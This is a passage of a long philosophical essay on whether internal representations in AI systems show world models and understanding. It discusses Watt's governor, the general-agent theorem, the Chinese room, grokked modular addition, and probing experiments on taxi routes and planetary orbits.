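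The philosopher Tim van Gelder found an even simpler example in the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms fall and the valve opens again.

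An engineer could do the same job with a device that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. That device would need symbols for the speed and the correction. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), van Gelder argued that Watt's governor has no representations. The angle of the arms matches the speed only when the engine runs steadily. Arms half a metre long then hang at about 45 degrees from the vertical at 50 turns a minute and at about 60 degrees at 60 turns a minute. When the speed and the angle are both changing, each affects the other, the angle acting through the valve, and they no longer match. Van Gelder thought that equations for this mutual influence explained the governor better than talk of representation could.

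William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does stand for the engine's speed, because the valve can respond to the speed only through the arms. Bechtel seems to be right by Harding's three conditions, since propping the arms up would make the valve respond as if the engine were running at a different speed. Even so, the governor represents only the engine's current speed, and nothing in it predicts what would happen if the valve opened further. The governor therefore shows that a system can be very good at one task while encoding very little.

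In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what they took to be a proof of the opposite, the "good regulator theorem". *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) quotes its conclusion, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, Conant and Ashby proved much less. They showed that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as orderly as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. A device that does the same thing in every state meets that requirement, even though it hardly models the system.

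### What a general agent must encode

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result by considering agents that can achieve many different goals. Their agent acts in a world with a finite number of states and can get from any state to any other. It sees the current state and chooses an action, and the world then moves to its next state with fixed probabilities. P is the probability of one such transition, for example that a door opens when a robot pushes it. They define a world model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities, which is a stronger sense of the term than in the Othello research.

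A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as getting to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate, d, limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If d is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance. The agent's policy is its complete rule for choosing actions, given its goal and what has happened so far.

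The theorem is that anyone who has the policy of such an agent can use it to estimate every transition probability, with an error no greater than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

for any n above 1. If P is 0.5, d is 0.1 and n is 11, the top of the fraction is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the bottom is 10 × 0.9 = 9. The square root of 0.5/9 is about 0.24.

| P | Depth n | Failure rate d | Largest error |
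| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

An error of 0.24 is large, since it allows any estimate between 0.26 and 0.74. The error shrinks as the goals get deeper. In the third row, the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, yet its policy is as informative as a much better agent's policy for shallower goals. In the last row, the possible error is greater than the probability, so the agent may treat a rare event as one that never happens.

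To see how the proof works, suppose that a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability P and then swings shut. The robot presses either a red or a blue button and then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. The robot cannot affect how often the door opens, so it can only choose the button with the likelier outcome.

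If P is 0.5, the chance of at most four openings is 0.38 and the chance of at most five is 0.62. A perfect robot will therefore press blue for every k up to 4 and red from 5 onwards. Someone who sees only which buttons it presses can divide 5 by 10 and conclude that the door opens about half the time. If P were 0.7, the robot would switch at 7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch anywhere from 4 to 6, so its choices are weaker evidence about the door, but more pushes would narrow the estimate. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push, each result and the final button press counts as one sub-goal.

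Richens and colleagues also tried this on trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that have only immediate goals. If a robot's only task is to have the door open at the next step, and it can either push or knock, it needs to know only that pushing works better. It will push whether that works 90 per cent of the time or 20 per cent. Richens and colleagues proved that even the best possible choices of such an agent put no limits on the transition probabilities. Watt's governor is much like such an agent, because it responds only to the present speed and has one goal.

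An agent that pursues one long-term goal falls somewhere in between. *How Much Information Does an Optimal Policy Contain About Its Environment?* considers agents that collect as much reward as possible over time. In almost every environment, each state has one best action, and such an agent must choose it. If every possible environment was equally likely beforehand, the policy of an agent with 20 states and five actions contains about 46 bits of information about the environment, or about 2.3 bits per state. Specifying the environment's transition probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits, so the policy contains a partial model at best.

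The theorem is consistent with part of Brooks's view. The agent in the proof can always see the current state of the world, so it doesn't need to store that state, just as Brooks's robot doesn't need to remember the chair. But an agent cannot observe what an action would do before taking it. To achieve many different long-term goals, it must get that information from somewhere else.

### A model in the behaviour and a model inside

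A policy can contain a world model in this sense even if no part of the agent is the model. The robot at the door might contain only an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and every history. For the ten pushes, the table would list blue for k up to 4 and red from 5 onwards, and the number 0.5 need not appear anywhere in it. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof does not show that an agent uses its world model, for planning or anything else, and does not settle what the agent knows.

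They do say that in a neural network the world model must be encoded in the activations, because the activations determine what the agent does. This doesn't seem to follow. The estimate of P comes from comparing the agent's choices for many values of k, but when the robot faces only one of them, its activations need only determine which button to press. The information must be in the weights, since they determine the choices for every k, but the proof does not specify in what form.

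Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided that the failure rate is below 0.5. (At 0.5, a robot could toss a coin to choose between the buttons every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.) The extension holds even in a world where every state looks the same. After pressing a button, the robot can move at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually push the door often enough. Only the first choice has to be right, and Cifuentes points out that this requires only calculating the odds. The result also requires goals about the real states, because a robot with goals only about its observations could perform perfectly in such a world without knowing anything about how the world works.

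Other extensions come closer to describing what is inside an agent. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, consider agents that see only part of their surroundings but can return to the start, and find that a model of what such an agent will observe can be recovered. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* covers agents that have to infer from experience which task or environment they face. Such an agent must hold in memory whatever it has learned about its present surroundings, and that memory is at least an internal state.

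"World model" is a loose term. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use it for video generators, simulators and much else, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The fourth premise is therefore true of sufficiently general agents if "encode" means that the information can be recovered from what they would do. This does not mean that researchers will find a structure they can read or edit. They did find one in the Othello network, but only by looking inside it.

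### One umbrella, two interpretations

Even with everything about Karl available, more than one interpretation of his beliefs and desires might fit. Suppose he takes an umbrella to work. He might think the chance of rain is 0.5 and dislike getting wet moderately, by 4 units. Or he might think the chance is 0.1 and dislike getting wet intensely, by 20 units. The expected unpleasantness of getting wet is 2 units in both cases, so if he dislikes carrying the umbrella by 1 unit, he has equally good reason to take it.

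A bet on rain would distinguish these two interpretations, since only the first Karl would consider even odds fair. More generally, decision theorists have proved that if someone's preferences are consistent in certain ways, one can calculate degrees of belief and desire that fit them. Lewis hoped that the interpreter could use such reasoning. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that existing theories do not make this possible, because the calculation either leaves more than one interpretation, does not apply to ordinary people, or needs information that the interpreter cannot get. They also stress that a preference already has content. The interpreter can tell from the physical facts that a woman reached for one cup and not another, but to conclude that she prefers tea to coffee, the interpreter must already know which one she thinks is tea.

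*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies this objection to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit an AI system equally well, the log will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. Sometimes no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this his credo, and it is more faith than argument. His later postscripts suggest, more usefully, that where the best interpretations conflict, one can credit Karl only with what they agree on. A thought log could record that he wants to stay dry and thinks it might rain, and leave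 the exact credence blank.

Looking inside an agent might also settle some of these cases. If one part of a network represented the chance of rain and another represented the dislike of getting wet, researchers could change only the first and see whether the network's bets changed. But a network may not represent the two separately, and if it doesn't, there may be no fact about which interpretation is right.

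### Readers and boundaries

A tourist leaflet seems to satisfy the first two premises as well. Tourists use it, and a researcher could print a version that puts the station south of the river and watch them set off in the wrong direction. This is much easier than editing a brain. The second premise therefore describes a practical advantage that depends on access, which researchers have with leaflets and language models but only to a small extent with people.

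What the leaflet means depends on its readers' conventions, and nothing in the leaflet settles which readers count. In an agent, the parts that use a state belong to the same system as the state, so we do not have to choose a reader. Better instruments would not give objects this advantage, though an object with one regular user, like Otto's notebook, shares some of it. Even in agents, the advantage is limited. We still cannot say exactly what the frog's signal is about, even though the frog uses it.

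The fourth premise also gives a reason in principle to treat the question about agents as easier, but the reason applies only to agents that can achieve many long-term goals. Such an agent must encode information about its surroundings, whereas a book can be blank or wrong on every page and still be a book.

All of this assumes that someone has already identified the agent. Lewis's interpreter knows which physical system is Karl, and Richens and colleagues begin with an agent, a list of its actions and an environment outside it. Flint's problem includes finding the agent in a sealed container where nothing is labelled.

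It can be hard to say what the agent includes, even in a system that people built. Suppose several copies of a language model work on a project and leave notes for one another in a shared file. The agent might be one copy, all the copies, or the copies and the file. If one copy writes down a plan and stops running, and no other copy has read the note yet, a researcher who examines only the activations of the running copies will not find the plan. Whether the agent has the plan depends on whether the researcher counts the file as part of the agent.

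## What internal representation shows about understanding

Even if researchers agreed on which system was the agent and could list everything it represented, they could still ask whether the system understood any of it. A student can know the date of every battle in a war without understanding why the war happened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with knowledge of single truths. Someone can learn that it is raining just by opening their eyes, even if they know almost nothing else about rain. Understanding is usually harder to get and concerns how things are connected. Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about a subject.

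Suppose a postman finds the low road flooded one morning. He knows that it rained in the hills overnight and that the river's sluice gate is stuck. He understands the flood if he also sees how the rain and the stuck gate together caused it. He can then work out that the road would have stayed dry if the gate had opened, and that it will probably flood again if it rains before anyone repairs the gate. A neighbour who had only memorised the facts could not work out either conclusion.

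Alison Hills holds that understanding why something happened involves being able to follow someone else's explanation, put it in your own words and work out what would follow in a similar case where the facts were different. For Stephen Grimm, a person who understands grasps a dependence in the world itself, such as how a water level depends on a gate. Neither account relies on the sudden feeling that everything makes sense, which believers in conspiracy theories often have too.

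Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that it is, and that luck can undermine it, just as a postman who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time. Pritchard, in *Knowledge and understanding*, denies that understanding consists in knowing causes. In one of his examples, a child learns from his father that faulty wiring burned down their house. The child knows the cause but doesn't understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. In another, someone gets the right explanation from a real fire officer who happens to be standing among people dressed as fire officers for a party. Pritchard thinks this person got the right answer too luckily to know the cause, but still understands why the house burned down. If Pritchard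 is right, looking inside a system could tell us more about what it understands than about what it knows, because understanding depends less on how the system got its information.

Zagzebski, in *Recovering Understanding*, suggests that what people grasp when they understand something is not propositional in structure. It might be a car, a piece of music or a network of causes, and people can represent such things with pictures or diagrams. The postman might picture the river with the gate across it, imagine raising the gate and see the water fall. Changing one part of the picture changes everything that depends on it, as on a map. But the structure of a thing does not determine the format in which people represent it, since an engineer could understand the same flood through equations.

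### A machine that looks everything up

Behaviour that shows understanding in a person might have a very different source in a machine. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued for this by describing a machine that looks up every reply in a table. People can type only a finite number of different things in an hour, so programmers could in principle list every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. Block's argument is about intelligence, but it applies equally to understanding.

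1. The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone typed during the hour.
2. An intelligent person could respond in exactly the same way, both to what people typed and to anything else they might have typed.
3. The person is intelligent but the machine is not, because it only passes on replies that its programmers chose.
4. Therefore, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

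Nobody could build this machine. If there were 10,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation in which the person spoke 20 times could go 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, different ways, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable, and that seems enough for a claim about what intelligence is. But a real machine that converses well for an hour cannot be using such a table, so its conversation is good evidence that it is organised in some more compact way.

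*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This reply has some merit, because a table written last year has no sensible answer to a question about the noise outside the window. Block's defenders could add entries for every possible signal from a microphone, but that would make the table even larger.

Better tests of behaviour showed that Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, could not do the arithmetic he seemed to do. When someone asked him for seven times two, he would tap his hoof 14 times. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the people he could see did not know the answer. Hans had been reacting to small movements that people made without noticing. Williams and colleagues recommend this kind of test for neural networks too, because how a system fails in unusual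 cases can show which method it uses.

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, doubts that tests designed for children or animals are enough for language models. When a child passes one, we already know that the child's brain is much like an adult's, so the child is unlikely to be a clever mimic. We don't have that knowledge about a system trained on a large part of the internet. Grzankowski concludes that researchers have to look at how the system produces its answers.

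### The Chinese room

Block's machine has the wrong sort of program for understanding, but Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that no program is enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He finds the characters in the rulebook by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes back other characters. The rulebook is so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker.

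1. A computer program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
2. Searle could carry out any such program for answering questions in Chinese.
3. He would still not understand Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
5. Therefore, no computer understands Chinese just because it runs a program.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, with its rulebook and scraps of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics respond that there would now be two systems in one head. If someone asked him in Chinese about his favourite food, he might name a dish he has never tasted, because the rules would produce the answer without drawing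 on anything he knows or likes.

Others suggested putting the computer in a robot to connect its symbols to cameras and limbs. Searle replied that the cameras would only send in more symbols. He thought that brains produce understanding through their particular causal powers, and that simulating a brain doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

Suppose the rulebook is a printout of a language model's weights, and Searle does all the multiplication by hand. When the question is about Greg, who lives in Italy, his worksheets will contain the matching tags that bind "Greg" to "Italy". If someone secretly swaps the tags, the answers he passes out will change, although he has never heard of Greg. His ignorance is therefore no evidence about what the worksheets represent. It seems equally weak as evidence about what the whole system understands, since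 he plays much the same role as a computer's electronics. This is a good reason to reject the inference that the computer doesn't understand Chinese because Searle doesn't, but it does not show that the system understands Chinese.

### Understanding as an ability

*The mark of understanding* (2021) argues that the proper mark of understanding is a set of abilities. If so, it should not matter whether a sentence, a diagram or a table gives someone those abilities. The postman understands the flood if he can explain it, predict the next one and say what would have prevented it.

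Block's machine is a problem for the ability view. Defenders of the view can accept that the machine understands, which few people would believe, or they can point out that its ability is oddly limited. The machine can learn a new word from someone and use it correctly, because its table includes conversations in which that happens. But after an hour it has nothing more to say, whereas someone who understood the subject could go on. The second answer is better, but it makes what is inside matter more to the ability view. We expect a person to continue and the machine to stop because we know how each produces its replies.

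*Understanding: Not Know-How* (2018) argues that understanding is not a kind of know-how, though the ability view might suggest that it is. The abilities involved in understanding are the ones people already use when they know ordinary facts. For example, anyone who knows that a gate is stuck can infer that someone should repair it, but making this inference is different from having the skill to repair it.

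### Concepts and facts in a language model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and they look for internal states that make those connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, which concern concepts, the state of the world and principles.

Beckmann and Queloz's example of a concept is the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to descriptions in other languages and to photographs. It reached its highest values only for this bridge, so it did not stand for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge itself.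 Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the unit works much like a human concept, because it brings many descriptions of one thing together and the model uses it. That conclusion is reasonable, but having a concept of the bridge does not require understanding its structure, since a person could recognise it from any angle without knowing what holds it up.

The second tier covers facts, including ones that change, such as the positions of the discs in the Othello experiments. A simpler case is a Claude model's completion of the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" raised the probability of several sports, including football. The name separately raised the probability of basketball and lowered that of the alternatives, and the two effects together produced the answer.

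By Kvanvig's standard, recalling a single fact like this is closer to ordinary knowledge than to understanding, although Beckmann and Queloz call it understanding of the state of the world. The Othello network is a better example of understanding because it has to combine the states of several squares to determine whether a move is legal.

### Adding by turning round a circle

Their example of a principle comes from a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023. Nanda's team trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding two numbers below 113 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For instance, 55 and 71 make 126, which becomes 13. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

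The network added numbers by rotation. On a circle with 12 steps, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network doesn't have to subtract 12 separately, because a full turn ends where it started.

The network stored each position as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5. It then combined them in the way that school trigonometry prescribes:

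cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the coordinates of 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

To choose an answer, the network in effect turned back from this position by each candidate number and took the cosine of the angle that remained. The cosine is 1 for the correct number, which leaves no angle, but it is nearly as high for the numbers on either side. To widen the gap, the network repeated the calculation on five circles that turned at different speeds and added the scores. With 12 steps, adding just a second circle that turns five times as fast lowers the neighbors' scores relative to the correct number's.

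| Candidate answer to 9 + 5 | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer leads by only 0.13 on the slow circle, but by 1 when the scores are added together.

The network learned this method only after memorising the sums in its training data. At first it got those sums right but failed on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent, a kind of sudden improvement that researchers call grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, this happened only when training included a penalty on large weights, which discouraged the network from keeping a long list of memorised sums.

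To see what had changed, they took the network at various points in training and removed either the rotation method or everything else. The rotation method had developed gradually, well before scores on new sums peaked. The final improvement came while the penalty was removing the memorised sums. So for a time, the network contained a general method that was hard to detect from its answers.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it brings thousands of separate facts under one true principle and can handle new cases. The network did more than memorise, but it could not work out 55 + 71 modulo 114, and nothing in it connected its numbers with counting or clocks. By Hills's standard, it had one part of an understanding of this kind of arithmetic.

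They also point out that the method was fixed once training ended, and contrast such cases with finding a new rule on the spot, which the ARC-AGI puzzles test and which language models long did poorly at. Later models have done much better, starting with OpenAI's o3, which scored far higher on the original puzzles than earlier language models.

### Shortcuts alongside general methods

Large models rarely use only one method for a task. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side, from word-for-word memory and crude shortcuts to general procedures. The Othello network, for example, contained rules of thumb that applied only to particular squares or late in the game, and in the last few moves it seemed to rely less on its representation of the board.

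A model can also contain a general procedure without always following it. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that follows the logical form of an argument regardless of its subject. Yet the models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one that all apples are fruits. Other mechanisms, which responded to the plausibility of the statements, overrode the logical one.

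People, too, sometimes judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion rather than by whether it is valid. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 89 per cent of valid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56 per cent of those with unbelievable ones. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut and overrule it, and that they look for a few principles to explain many things, while models seem to have little central control of this kind. This may be a difference of degree. Either way, someone who finds a general mechanism in a network still has to check how often it determines the answer.

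Some of these mechanisms can be separated. In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the weights in a language model that mattered only for particular inputs and kept those that many inputs shared. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact.

### Good directions from a bad map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how a system can look as if it has a model of its world. In a version of Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and any column that is not full is a legal move. A program that chooses columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

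Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. They turned each journey into a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The transformer trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a legal turn, and 97 per cent of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from that transformer's activations 91 per cent of the time.

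The team then compared pairs of routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, but the transformer scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recognising this. The team also tried to draw the street map implied by the routes of a transformer trained on random journeys. They had to include streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map.

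Detours showed why this matters. The team sometimes replaced the transformer's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1 per cent of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99 to 66 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent cut it to 6 per cent. The transformer trained on random journeys performed far better with detours, and it scored higher, at 0.50, on recognising that two routes had reached the same place. Its training journeys had included many more ways of continuing from each corner.

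So researchers could read the taxi's position from a network that did not treat that position consistently. This is a warning about probes in particular, because the team did not test whether the network used the information the probe found. A network that used one state for each intersection, whichever route the taxi took to get there, would have passed the test with two routes.

The failure may come partly from the networks and the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with narrower, 48-layer transformers, because extra layers help a transformer keep track of a changing position. Adding layers improved performance substantially, but widening them hardly helped. The study also avoided journeys that required longer planning than those in the training data, since a network with a good map could still plan badly. These changes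 make it harder to blame the bad map on prediction itself.

### Ellipses and forces

An astronomer can predict a planet's path in two ways. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, so the astronomer can fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and assume the planet will keep following it. The astronomer can also use Isaac Newton's law of gravity to calculate the force on the planet at each moment, and from that its next position. Only the second method would help predict what would happen if another star came close.

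In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of orbits, and it predicted new ones almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The search found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The search did recover Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

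*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which intervals were close together. It never learned this well, and without accurate distances it could not have calculated a force.

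Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What their transformers learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes scored 0.998 out of 1 when reading the shape of the ellipse, but only about 0.9 when reading the force. With two positions, the pattern reversed, and the probes scored 0.999 for the force.

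Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's speed. Suppose a planet moves along a line from 10 to 12 in one time step. Without any force it would reach 14 next, but if gravity pulls it back by 1, it will reach 13. The force can also be calculated from the last two positions and the predicted one: 13 − 2 × 12 + 10 = −1. A probe could therefore recover the force even if the transformer had made its prediction in some other way. To show that the transformer uses the force, researchers would have to change the part of its state that the probe reads and see whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

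The transformers with longer memories also made better long-range predictions, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Judging these networks only by accuracy would therefore have favored the ones that had learned less about why planets move as they do. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. They suspect that only networks with Newton's method would work in situations quite unlike their training, which would be the more important test of understanding.

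### What finding a representation can establish

Having a representation is not enough for understanding. A thermostat can meet Harding's conditions for having one, but it understands nothing about heat. Even representing a general principle is not enough if the system usually relies on shortcuts to produce its answers.

Whether understanding requires a representation is harder to settle. On the ability view it does not, at least in principle. Block's argument shows at most that some kinds of inner organisation rule out intelligence; it does not specify which kind intelligence requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions that people may grasp some causes directly, by handling things. A mechanic might learn how an engine's parts affect each other by working on it, and only later form a mental picture.

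A stronger practical argument makes it reasonable to expect representations in any real system that understands a complicated subject, without making them part of the definition of understanding. A finite system that copes with far more situations than it could store separately has to reuse what it has learned, as the addition network reused its circles. The states it reuses will often meet Harding's conditions, because they carry information that the system relies on and can get wrong. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also supports this expectation for agents with many long-term goals, although it does not show that the information is held in a separate part of the agent.

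A representation is the strongest evidence of understanding when researchers know what else depends on it. Suppose researchers give a language model an account of the postman's flood, then change its internal state for the gate from stuck to open. If the model now describes the gate as open but still predicts that the road will be under water, it has stored a fact about the gate without connecting it to the flood. If it also predicts a dry road, sends the school bus along it and no longer recommends a repair, the state is part of something much more like the postman's understanding.

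Searle would not accept even this, since the edited model would still be handling symbols according to rules. But he never identified the causal powers that he thought brains have and programs lack. Until someone does, we cannot test whether the postman has them and the model does not.
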